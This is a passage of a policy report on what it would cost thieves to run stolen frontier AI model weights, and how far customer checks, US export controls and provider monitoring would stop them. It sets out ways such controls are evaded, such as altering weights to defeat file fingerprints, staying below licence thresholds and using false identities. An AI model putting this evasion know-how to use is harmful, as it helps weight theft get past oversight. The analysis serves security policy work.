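Many people in rich countries could afford $960, or the $4,100 needed to rent a server for eight hours a day over two weeks. Fewer could spend $15,000, and hardly any could buy the server. Money becomes a real obstacle for an individual if the stolen model is much larger than the example. A ten-trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would need five B300 servers, and renting them for eight hours a day over two weeks would cost about $42,000. Money would be a similar obstacle even with the smaller model if the provider rented only by the month.

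The criminal group's $124,000 is a serious expense for a new gang but a modest one for a group that collects ransoms in the millions. Criminals also get computing without paying, by hijacking other people's machines and accounts or by leaving bills unpaid. In the United States, Charles Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud after prosecutors accused him of cheating two cloud companies out of more than $3.5 million of computing, which he used to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency. At the November price, $3.5 million would rent an H200 server for almost 4,000 days, 28 times what the group needs. But hijacked accelerators would be harder to keep, because each server adds nearly $900 a day to somebody's bill and paying customers are waiting for machines.

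For a company, money is the main obstacle. Higher rents also reduce the financial benefit of theft. Avoiding a training cost of $78 million would now save 14% to 30% of the combined cost of training and servers in the first year, compared with a quarter to a half at the $2 rate. Long contracts would offset some of this drop. The largest technology companies could easily pay, since four of them plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and their equipment.

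A state with a large military budget can afford any of these bills. At American prices, 410 to 1,110 B300 servers would cost roughly $225 million to $610 million. At the $1.1 million per server that TechSpot reports for China, they would cost $450 million to $1.2 billion, which the Chinese government could still afford. A state would have more difficulty finding that many machines for sale and getting them past export controls.

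## Customer checks and export controls

A thief who can pay for accelerators may still have to get past rules about who can use them. In a customer check, a cloud company verifies the identity of a person opening an account. An export licence is a government's permission to send chips to a particular country or buyer. A limit on remote access applies to chips already abroad and restricts which foreign companies can use them over a network.

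US rules matter most because Nvidia and AMD are American companies and US export law applies to their chips worldwide. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls.

### Checks when a customer signs up

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The proposal had three parts, according to the law firm Blank Rome. Companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, would have had to run written identification programmes similar to those of banks. The department would have been able to bar certain foreigners, or people in certain countries, from using American providers. The companies would also have had to report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking.

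The reporting duty covered training, which a thief doesn't need to do once they have the weights. Someone who rented a server to run a stolen model would have had to give a name, an address and payment details, but running the model probably wouldn't have led to a report.

The proposal appears never to have become law. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Cloud companies still have their own reasons to check customers, mainly to make sure the customers pay, but even those checks can fail, as they did in the Charles Parks fraud case.

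An identity check is also weak against a first-time offender, who would pass with a real name, a working credit card and no criminal record. The check would leave a record that police could use later, which might deter some people. An organised group could get around the check by using false or borrowed identities, acting through a front company, or breaking into someone else's account.

### From shipping chips to renting them

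BIS has restricted sales of advanced accelerators to China since October 2022, but for years Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to advice BIS gave in 2009 and repeated in 2014. BIS reasoned that a company providing computing power over a network doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology, so nothing is exported. According to National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers.

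The Biden administration published a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. It would have required licences for chip exports worldwide, on terms that varied by country group, and it also covered exports of the weights of certain closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and BIS repealed nearly all of it in November 2026, including the control on weights. Removing that control makes little difference to theft, because people who steal weights wouldn't have applied for a licence to export them.

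In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against exporting certain chips to China with case-by-case review. In March, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have limited AI chip exports worldwide, according to PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026).

To address the rental gap, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the bill would give BIS the power to regulate remote access to controlled goods and to decide which goods, countries and uses to cover, but wouldn't itself ban anything. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November.

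The Senate's version applies only to customers who rent bare machines. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a policy institute, argues that the bill should also cover managed platforms, where the provider supplies the software for training or running models. This gap probably matters less for stolen weights, because a thief using a managed platform would have to load the files into the provider's software, which seems riskier than renting a bare machine.

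### The rule of November 2026

BIS then issued an interim final rule without waiting for the new law. Such a rule takes effect before the public has commented on it, and this one came into force on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions on chip sales.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced accelerators, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States if the data centre gives companies from listed countries access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. The listed countries are Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company is from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. Unlike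 the 2024 proposal, the rule covers running models as well as training them. Its main exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the licensing duties fall on suppliers of chips and servers and on whoever holds the hardware afterwards, including a foreign data centre that had no part in importing it. The data centres' customers don't apply for the licences. A data centre also needs a licence to start using its existing chips to serve Chinese companies above the limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that data centres already doing so have 90 days to get one, which gives them until mid-February 2027.

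Suppliers need a licence only if they know about the restricted use, but BIS's definition of knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. Suppliers have to obtain records of the data centre's customer checks, which must cover whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. They also have to keep these records, according to a second article from National Law Review (2026). If the data centre can't or won't provide the information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before shipping.

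The duty can extend several steps beyond the direct customer, so data centres may need to know who their customers' customers are. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a customer from an unlisted country who rents computing and uses it to train AI models for a Chinese company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give data centres the right to ask for this information.

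The rule might not survive in its present form. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate rentals. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule without such a law. BIS also claims that a 2023 control already covered chips supplied to a data centre where a company from a listed country uses more than half of the computing. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about past arrangements open to challenge, and companies that relied on the older advice have a strong reason to challenge them.

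### What 12,000,000 TPP buys

A chip's TPP depends on how much arithmetic it can do and how precise the numbers are:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bits per number

The formula counts a multiply-accumulate operation, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, as two operations. Counted this way, an H100 can do nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000. National Law Review gives a more exact figure of 15,832 for both the H100 and the H200.

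Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives just under 758, so the limit allows 757 of these chips, or 94 complete servers of eight. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a figure of about 750 chips from the news site TechCrunch. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence.

The next table shows how many copies of two models would fit on the largest number of complete servers the limit allows. The example model is Mistral Large 4 at one byte per parameter.

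| Chip | TPP per chip | Eight-chip servers within the limit | Copies of the example model | Copies of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 94 | 94 | 47 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 41 | 41 | 20 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 27 | 54 | 27 |

The limit is looser for H200s than for newer chips because TPP measures computing speed, while the number of model copies that can run depends on memory. 94 H200 servers have about 70% more memory than 27 B300 servers. The rule also treats an H100 as equal to an H200, although the H100 has only 57% of the memory.

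An installation of 94 H200 servers could run roughly 2,500 to 6,900 agents at once, based on the earlier estimate of 27 to 73 agents per server for large installations. Renting the servers at November's median price would cost about $83,000 a day, so most thieves would run out of money long before they reached the limit.

### Whether the rule reaches a small thief

One H200 server has about 127,000 TPP, or 1% of the trigger. The person with 1,000 questions needs one such server. The criminal group's small installation runs only ten agents per server, so it needs five servers for its 50 agents, or about 5% of the trigger. Even a much larger stolen model, with ten trillion parameters at two bytes each, would stay below the trigger. It would need 19 H200 servers (20% of the trigger) or 10 B300 servers (36%).

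The company serving a million customers would need 6 to 16 times the trigger, and the state running 30,000 agents would need 4 to 12 times.

Even without the size limit, the rule usually wouldn't apply to a small thief, such as an individual in Ohio or a gang in Romania, because it covers only companies connected to the listed countries. The rule also excludes data centres inside the United States, since a chip installed there hasn't been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent a hundred servers in Virginia without triggering the new licence requirement, although other laws might apply.

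As BIS now interprets it, the 2023 control could reach smaller customers, because it depends on a customer's share of a data centre's computing, not the amount used. For example, a Chinese company that rented three of the five servers in a very small data centre would be the main user. But the control applies only to companies from listed countries, and a thief could avoid it by renting from a larger data centre.

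BIS would have to lower the trigger by about 99% to cover a single H200 server. Suppliers and data centres would then have to trace the ownership of almost every customer who rents a complete server, and the rule still wouldn't apply to the individual in Ohio. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power, and it isn't a substitute for checks on small customers.

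### What a provider can see

A cloud company that rents out a bare server knows who opened the account, how they pay and which network addresses they connect from. It can measure how much power the server draws, how busy the accelerators are and how much data goes in and out. It normally doesn't look at the customer's files or what their programs are doing, and business customers would object if it did.

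None of those measurements would identify a stolen model. Loading and running one involves a large download, heavy memory use, and bursts of activity when requests arrive. A company running Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro for its staff produces the same pattern. A model with an unusual design might have slightly different timings, but to recognize it the provider would have to know those timings, which the model's developer has reasons not to publish.

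Large-scale training is easier to recognise because it keeps many servers fully busy for weeks while they exchange large amounts of data. The provider can see that something big is under way even if it can't tell what, but it would see no such pattern from a thief using one server.

Providers could search customers' storage for stolen files if the developer gave them the files' fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. This would catch a thief who stored an exact copy. But any change to a file changes its fingerprint, and thieves have a reason to change the files, since converting the weights to a smaller format reduces the number of accelerators they need. To recognize altered copies, a provider would have to read the weights themselves, including those of every other customer.

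Questioning the model would be a better test, because models answer in recognisable ways and the developer could probably identify its own from a few dozen answers. If the thief sells public access, the developer can sign up as a customer and ask the questions, but neither the developer nor the provider can send questions to a model that is used privately.

Confidential computing hides even more from the provider. The server's processor encrypts the customer's data in memory with keys that the provider can't read, and the accelerator encrypts what it exchanges with the processor and blocks outside access to its memory. The customer can get a signed statement from the hardware that this protection is on. The provider can still see the account, the payments, the power use and the volume of network traffic, but it can't inspect the weights, the questions or the answers.

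Banning this kind of encryption would be a poor response, because the encryption also protects weights from theft. A developer that rents servers from a cloud company can use it to stop that company's staff, and anyone who breaks into its systems, from copying the model. Hospitals and banks use it for similar reasons, so a customer's request for encryption is weak evidence of a crime.

### A state with its own accelerators

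A state may not need to rent accelerators. China is the most important case, because Chinese companies already have many. IAPS cites reports that China could be renting computing power equal to 670,000 H100s and calculates that this would raise its total by about 60%. These figures imply a stock of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents without the rented ones (670,000 / 0.6). This estimate is rough because it depends on second-hand reports and on how IAPS's source converts different chips into H100s.

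The state in the earlier estimate needed 3,300 to 8,900 accelerators to run 30,000 agents, which is 0.3% to 0.8% of that stock. If the stolen model had ten times as many active parameters as the example, the state would need roughly 3% to 8%. Either amount is large enough that companies would notice the machines were missing, but a determined government could easily obtain that many.

Some of China's accelerators are legal imports. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026. Less advanced chips can still run a stolen model well. In LMSYS's tests, for example, H20s ran V4 Pro quickly for a single user despite their weak arithmetic performance. A control based on arithmetic performance therefore limits inference less than it limits training.

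Many more chips could have arrived under licence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China. If all had arrived and each equalled an H100, they would have increased the stock by nearly 80%. For this kind of thief, a US licensing decision can matter more than any check by a cloud company.

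Other chips arrive through diversion, in which a buyer in an unrestricted country passes them on illegally. Lau and colleagues describe allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, helped supply restricted chips to China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell to them. The new rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, mainly because of the risk of diversion. It exempts American-owned recipients whose suppliers file monthly reports.

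The total amount of diversion is hard to know. SMM's reports list prices for buying and renting H100 servers in China, even though American companies couldn't legally sell H100s to Chinese buyers, so some trade must exist. But B300 servers cost nearly twice as much in China as in the United States, which suggests that the controls keep supply well below demand.

Chinese companies also design their own accelerators, and US controls are meant to slow their manufacture. National Law Review explains that a company could have its designs made at a factory outside China, and that the November rule gives such factories fewer ways to treat a chip as uncontrolled. The US has less control over production inside China, although limits on chipmaking equipment can slow it. Domestic chips would be less convenient for a thief at first, because stolen serving code written for Nvidia's accelerators would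 need adapting. A state could assign engineers to adapt the code, and they would have to do so only once.

Congress may soon tighten these controls through the annual defence bill, which had not passed as of early December 2026. Eastland reports that congressional leaders and the relevant committee heads had agreed to attach three measures to the bill and expected to release the full text within days. The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. Eastland says the sales ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version as permanent. The MATCH Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

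The third measure, the Chip Security Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia has announced that specialised cloud companies outside the United States must install software that can report the location of Nvidia processors. Tracking could expose a diverted server, but it wouldn't show what a server is running, so it wouldn't help against a thief who runs stolen weights on a server rented in a permitted place.

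Export controls on new chips can't stop a state that already owns a million accelerators from running a copy of almost any stolen model, but they do affect how many copies it can run. If the November rule ended all the renting that IAPS describes, China's total would fall by three-eighths, from about 1.8 million H100-equivalents to 1.1 million. If China used a fixed share of that total for the stolen model, the number of copies it could run would fall by the same fraction.

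This effect would mostly be indirect. A government would probably prefer not to run a stolen model on a foreign company's servers, where the theft might be discovered. But Chinese companies that lose their rented machines will need more of the accelerators at home, so the government would disrupt their business more by taking them. The rule also allows smaller rentals. If the limit applies to all customers from listed countries together, as most of the law firms describe it, nearly 900 data centres could each stay just below it and together supply as much as China reportedly rents now. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as applying to a single company, which would make it even looser.

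Running fewer copies of the model would hinder the state more if it wanted to automate research on the developer's scale than if it wanted help with a few military or intelligence projects. The controls would limit countries with far fewer accelerators than China sooner, but a country such as North Korea would still need only one or two diverted servers to run a first copy.

### Stricter checks on customers

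The best argument for stricter customer checks is that the cloud provider may be the only company able to notice a small-scale thief. Export controls don't apply to the person with 1,000 questions, the developer can't see what the stolen model is doing, and $960 of rent isn't much of an obstacle. Verifying customers' identities would at least make anonymous use harder. It would also give investigators somewhere to start if they learned that a model had leaked and suspected that someone had run it on rented machines.

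Such a check could be fairly narrow. Running a large model at a useful speed takes several linked accelerators, so a rule could apply to rentals of complete servers and ignore ordinary websites and storage. The 2024 proposal was much broader. Slack, Duffy and colleagues noted in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the proposal's definition of infrastructure included services that deliver web pages or look up internet addresses, and they called the requirements potentially burdensome. A provider that rents out a few hundred servers would find a bank-style programme expensive, while Amazon or Microsoft could spread the cost over millions of customers.

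Screening for suspicious behaviour would be harder to justify than checking identities, because thieves are rare among customers. Suppose 50,000 customers rent complete servers in a year and five of them have stolen weights. A screening method that caught four of the five and wrongly flagged 1% of the other customers would produce about 500 false alarms, or 125 for each thief caught. A real method would probably do worse, since a stolen model looks like any other from the outside.

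Privacy groups objected to the 2024 proposal, even though it was mainly about foreigners. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) noted in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that providers would also have to ask Americans for documents to show that they weren't foreign. Providers would have to keep foreign customers' payment details, and the network address, date and time of each connection, for long periods. CDT argued that this might violate European data protection law. It also argued that the duty to report customers who train certain models would force providers to disclose information that the Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law, forbids them to hand over without legal process.

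These objections apply more strongly to record-keeping and reporting than to a one-time identity check. A provider could verify a customer's identity and keep only what it needs to answer a court order. That would address much of CDT's complaint, but nobody would look at the records until after a suspected crime.

The more serious problem is that an American law would bind only American providers and their resellers. Accelerators can be rented in many countries, and a thief needs only one provider that doesn't check. One way around this may be to follow the November rule, which uses the supply of American chips to make foreign data centres examine their customers. BIS could in principle require identity checks in the same way, but the legal doubts about the present rule would apply to them too.

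Even a worldwide requirement would miss people who use hijacked accounts, workplace machines or their own computers, such as the five DGX Sparks that can hold the example model.

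## How fast the hardware barrier falls

Weights don't wear out, so a thief who can't afford to run a stolen model in 2026 can keep the files and try again when hardware is cheaper. How long that takes depends on how fast the cost of running those particular weights falls. Most published figures on the falling cost of AI instead measure the cost of reaching a given level of performance with the cheapest model available at the time. That cost falls much faster, because developers keep releasing smaller models that perform as well as older, larger ones.

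### The price of equal performance

Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching a given score fell on six tests of AI models, using data up to early 2025. For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the price fell by a factor of 40 a year. Across the 21 combinations of test and score in Epoch's table, the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of about 50. The fastest falls came in the last year of the data, and Epoch is less sure that those will continue.

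Much of the saving came from smaller models. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and scored 33% on GPQA Diamond. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 cost 12 cents and scored 53%. Phi 4 has 15 billion parameters, while Epoch AI lists an estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, whose size OpenAI hasn't published. Phi 4 fits on a gaming card, but someone who had stolen GPT-4 would still need two H200 servers to hold it at one byte per parameter.

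*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower fall, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and late 2025. It measured the cost of running a whole test, so a model that costs less per token but writes long chains of reasoning doesn't look cheaper than it is. Its data also start later than Epoch's and include many more models for each test.

Gundlach and colleagues then tried to separate the causes. Anyone can host an open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of the machines, and the trend for open models should mostly exclude the effect of companies cutting their profit margins. To remove the effect of cheaper hardware, they assumed that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, so they divided the yearly factor by 1.43. They attribute the remaining factor of about 3 to better algorithms. In the table below, the factors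 in each row multiply to the total. The last column is the gap between the trends for all models and for open ones.

| Test | Total yearly fall | Hardware | Algorithms | Competition and other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 1.43 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Practice problems for AIME, a US mathematics contest | 11.7 | 1.43 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

These estimates are rough. For GPQA Diamond, the 90% confidence interval for the algorithmic factor runs from 1.5 to 6.8. The table also leaves out any model that scored lower and had a higher price than an earlier one. Among all open models, the price of a given GPQA score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, and the data are consistent with no fall.

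*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, which are annual falls of 47% and 36% respectively. The tiers are product classes, so the quality within each has probably risen while the price fell.

### What makes an existing copy cheaper

Much of the algorithmic factor doesn't help the thief. A better training method produces different weights, so using it requires a new training run. The stolen model still has the same number of parameters and needs as many multiplications per token as it did on the day of the theft. The thief could train a smaller model on the stolen model's answers, a method called distillation, but that is a separate training project, and the smaller model would probably be worse at hard tasks.

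A fixed model gets cheaper to run when hardware rental prices fall, when serving software gets more tokens out of the same machines, or when new chips produce more tokens per dollar. Converting the weights to a smaller number format also lowers the cost, but a thief can do that only once or twice before the model's answers get much worse.

Prices of open models are a better guide to how fast the hardware barrier falls than prices of closed models. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case of a closed model's price changing after release, but developers may have kept the savings. In Epoch's price table, the price of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters fell from 20 to 13 cents per million tokens between December 2023 and April 2024, and the price of the version with 13 billion fell from 35 to 22 cents. At that rate, prices would fall by a factor of three to four in a year. But four months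 is a short period, both models are tiny by current standards, and some of the fall may have come from hosts accepting lower profits.

Software gains on larger models seem smaller. In a test, the SGLang team got about 50% more output per server from DeepSeek's model than DeepSeek's own service did on similar chips, and some of that gain probably came from the steady test load.

New chips can bring much larger gains. SemiAnalysis wrote in May 2026 that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators could generate 30 times as many tokens a second on frontier workloads as the older Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) had a year before. On the US government's measure of computing power, Blackwell's B300 is only 3.4 times as powerful as the H200. Most of the gain must therefore have come from other sources, probably better software, faster links among many accelerators and smaller number formats. The models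 being run may also have changed. A B200 rents for 1.7 times the price of an H200, so a large operator that got the whole gain on a stolen model would pay about a seventeenth as much for each token.

A thief serving only a few users gains much less from new chips. In LMSYS's tests, a B300 server running V4 Pro for a single user was only 1.4 times as fast as a server of H20s, whose memory is as large and fast as an H200's. A B300 rents for twice as much as an H200, so each token would cost roughly 40% more on the B300.

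Fast memory hasn't become cheaper to rent either. At one byte per parameter, the example model, Mistral Large 4, fits on eight H200s or four B300s. At November's median prices, the eight H200s cost $36.88 an hour and the four B300s cost $37.28. New chips have greatly reduced the cost of each further unit of work (c in the earlier formula, F + c × n) for operators large enough to keep the chips busy. They have hardly changed the cost of getting the model to run at all (F), which makes up most of the bill for a thief operating on a small scale.

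### Rents rose in 2026

Small thieves therefore depend mainly on what accelerators cost to rent. H100 rents rose, although SemiAnalysis says most of the industry expected until late 2025 that they would drop considerably as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. The table shows the price range for the middle half of the market in one-year H100 contracts, from SemiAnalysis's price history.

| Period | Price per accelerator-hour | Midpoint |
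|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 |
| April–June 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $2.35 |
| October–December 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

The midpoint fell by about 20% a year until October 2025, then rose 38% in five months, returning to its spring 2024 level. Some customers renewed H100 contracts in early 2026 at the same rate they had signed two or three years earlier.

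In October 2026, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported that rents had risen since January by 160% for H200s, 120% for B200s and 35% for H100s (Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*). Rent for the A100, a six-year-old chip, had also risen. The firm used data from Ornn, a company that helps startups rent accelerators. Andreessen Horowitz isn't a neutral observer, since its crypto fund led an earlier investment in Ornn (Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*). IREN, a cloud company, told investors in November that it had contracted H100s "at double the original pricing", but it didn't say when it had set the original price (NewsBreak's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*).

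Other measures show a smaller rise. In April, TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) cited Chinese sources who thought 40% overstated the increase in H100 rents since October 2025. Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية* gives an October 2026 rental price of $2.77 for an H100, from the data company Silicon Data. It also reports that H100 rents peaked at $8 in early 2024 and fell below $2 in late 2025, so the recent rise has reversed only a small part of the earlier fall in short-term prices.

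H200 prices matter more than H100 prices to thieves with large models, because the H200 has much more memory. If advertised H200 prices rose by the same 160% as in Ornn's data, the criminal group's four weeks with five servers would have cost about $48,000 in January and $124,000 in November.

### The memory-chip shortage

Part of the rise comes from demand, which SemiAnalysis attributes to coding agents, image and video generation, and AI companies that have recently raised money. Another part comes from a shortage of memory chips. A server needs ordinary memory, flash storage and the fast memory inside each accelerator, and all three were scarce in 2026. SemiAnalysis expected first-quarter contract prices for two common types of ordinary memory to be about four and five times their level a year earlier. In May it said memory prices had risen sixfold over the past year.

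Higher memory prices pushed up rental prices even for H100s that were already running. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, so cloud companies planning new installations faced a higher purchase price and a lower return. Some delayed or dropped their plans. As a result, fewer new machines reached the rental market, and customers competed for the existing ones.

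The shortage also affects thieves who buy hardware instead of renting it. The memory for the 768 GB computer described earlier cost about $9,400 at August prices. If its price had risen fivefold, like the contract prices SemiAnalysis reported, then a year earlier it would have cost about $2,000. In China, a state thief might have to buy smuggled chips. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* cites a Financial Times report that black-market prices for restricted Nvidia chips there more than doubled in the first half of the year.

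### One server over five years

The next table shows how the annual cost of renting eight H200s would change over five years, starting from November's price. In the first case, rents fall 30% a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues assume for hardware. In the second, they don't change. In the third, they rise 30% a year for two years and then fall 30% a year.

| Year | Falling | Flat | Rising, then falling |
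|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $323,000 | $323,000 | $323,000 |
| 2 | $226,000 | $323,000 | $420,000 |
| 3 | $158,000 | $323,000 | $546,000 |
| 4 | $111,000 | $323,000 | $382,000 |
| 5 | $78,000 | $323,000 | $267,000 |
| Total | $896,000 | $1,615,000 | $1,938,000 |

In the fifth year, the criminal group's four weeks would cost about $30,000 if rents had fallen steadily. If rents had risen first, the same four weeks would cost about $210,000 at the peak in the third year and about $103,000 in the fifth. Many groups could still afford the peak price, so none of these cases would stop a successful gang.

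The first case may be too favourable to thieves. Gundlach and colleagues took their 30% figure from an Epoch AI analysis whose title refers to performance per dollar, and a 30% gain in performance per dollar lowers cost by only 23%. Even before the shortage, H100 rental prices fell by only about 20% a year.

Contracts of different lengths give some idea of what the market expects. Salas (2026), in *Measuring AI Usage Supply-Demand*, explains the principle. If a customer can rent for one year or for five, the two prices together imply a rent for the later years:

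rent in years 2–5 = (5 × five-year rate − one-year rate) ÷ 4

In October 2026, a Chinese provider asked 84,000 yuan a month for each H100 server on a five-year lease, while another offer, for a one-year lease, was 87,000 yuan a month. Both prices are from Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. They imply an average of 83,250 yuan a month for years two through five, only 4% less than in the first year, which is close to the flat case.

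IREN's contracts imply a much steeper fall. It signed a five-year contract for $22 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment and a shorter one for more than $40 million. If the shorter contract lasts one year, the implied rent for the remaining four years averages at most $17.5 million a year, less than half the first year's. But the five-year customer also paid about 90% of the cost of the accelerators in advance, which should have earned it a discount, so IREN and its customers may expect a smaller fall.

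Other evidence is also mixed. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* (August 2026) discusses a claim by John Arnold, a member of Meta's board, that the market is "backwardated", meaning that computing is expensive now and people expect it to be cheaper later. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some companies were paying more than the current on-demand price for long contracts to secure future supply. Those prices may reflect the companies' fear of going without machines rather than the rental prices they expect.

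CME Group, an American exchange company, plans to offer futures contracts on H100 and B200 rental prices up to 36 months ahead. Those would be a better guide, but regulators had not approved them by November. Two investors told Newcomer that they had turned down deals in this area because they couldn't tell whether the shortage was permanent or temporary.

Supply may be slow to catch up because, as Salas points out, grid connections, permits and data centres can take years. Demand is also growing fast. Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil* cites a Boston Consulting Group forecast that yearly spending on AI computing will grow from about $360 billion in 2025 to $2.3 trillion by 2030. A steady fall of 30% a year from 2026 therefore looks unlikely. The third case is more plausible because high rents encourage companies to build and new chips eventually make old ones less attractive, but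 the timing is a guess.

### How long a thief would have to wait

If rents do fall steadily, the wait depends on how far the thief's budget is from the current price:

years = log(current cost ÷ budget) ÷ log(1 ÷ (1 − yearly fall))

If costs fall 30% a year, they halve in just under two years and drop to a tenth in six and a half. At 20% a year, they take about three years to halve and about ten to drop to a tenth. The table applies the formula to three of the earlier examples, with made-up budgets.

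| Thief | Cost in November 2026 | Budget | Wait at 30% a year | Wait at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, ten-trillion-parameter model for two weeks | $42,000 | $5,000 | 6 years | 9.5 years |
| Criminal group, 50 agents for four weeks | $124,000 | $25,000 | 4.5 years | 7 years |
| Company, a million customers for a year | $184 million | $20 million | 6 years | 10 years |

The company's wait could be much shorter, because it also gains from better software and more productive chips. If the output of each rented machine doubled every year while rents fell 30%, the company's costs would fall to its budget in about two years. The person gains little from higher output, because their main cost is renting the five servers needed to hold the model, however fast they run.

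A thief who waits can also take advantage of temporary price dips. Someone who stole a model in 2023 and checked H100 prices every few months would have found the cheapest contracts in October 2025, just before prices rose.

For these thieves, hardware delays the use of the model but doesn't prevent it. How much the delay helps depends on the kind of danger the model poses. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, its developer and lawful customers can use it to find and repair many of those flaws while the thief waits. Help with making a weapon might be just as dangerous six years later, unless governments use the time to prepare.

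### Newly stolen models need more

The hardware barrier to using any one stolen model tends to fall over the years, but it starts higher for each new generation of models. DeepSeek's R1, one of the largest open models of January 2025, takes up 671 GB. Kimi K3, released 18 months later, takes up 2.3 times as much, even with most of its parameters in four bits, which is growth of about 75% a year. Even if the cost of renting memory fell 30% a year, the cost of holding the newest model would still rise by about 23% a year. Two models from different companies are weak evidence for a trend, but they suggest that the barrier is unlikely to fall for thieves of the latest models.

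Longer reasoning has a similar effect, as Ord argued. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of testing new models had stayed level or risen, even though the price of reaching any given score was falling quickly. For some models, one run of SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, cost thousands of dollars. They attribute these costs to larger models and longer chains of reasoning. A thief who stole the best model every year would probably find that each one could do more but cost at least as much to run as the last.

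### Lawful models that catch up

A thief who only wants the stolen model's level of performance may be able to get it legally from an open model on a much cheaper machine. In 2025, Epoch AI compared the best closed models with open models small enough to run on a single gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. The small models matched the best performance of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. Epoch had earlier estimated that open models of any size lagged closed ones by 5 to 22 months.

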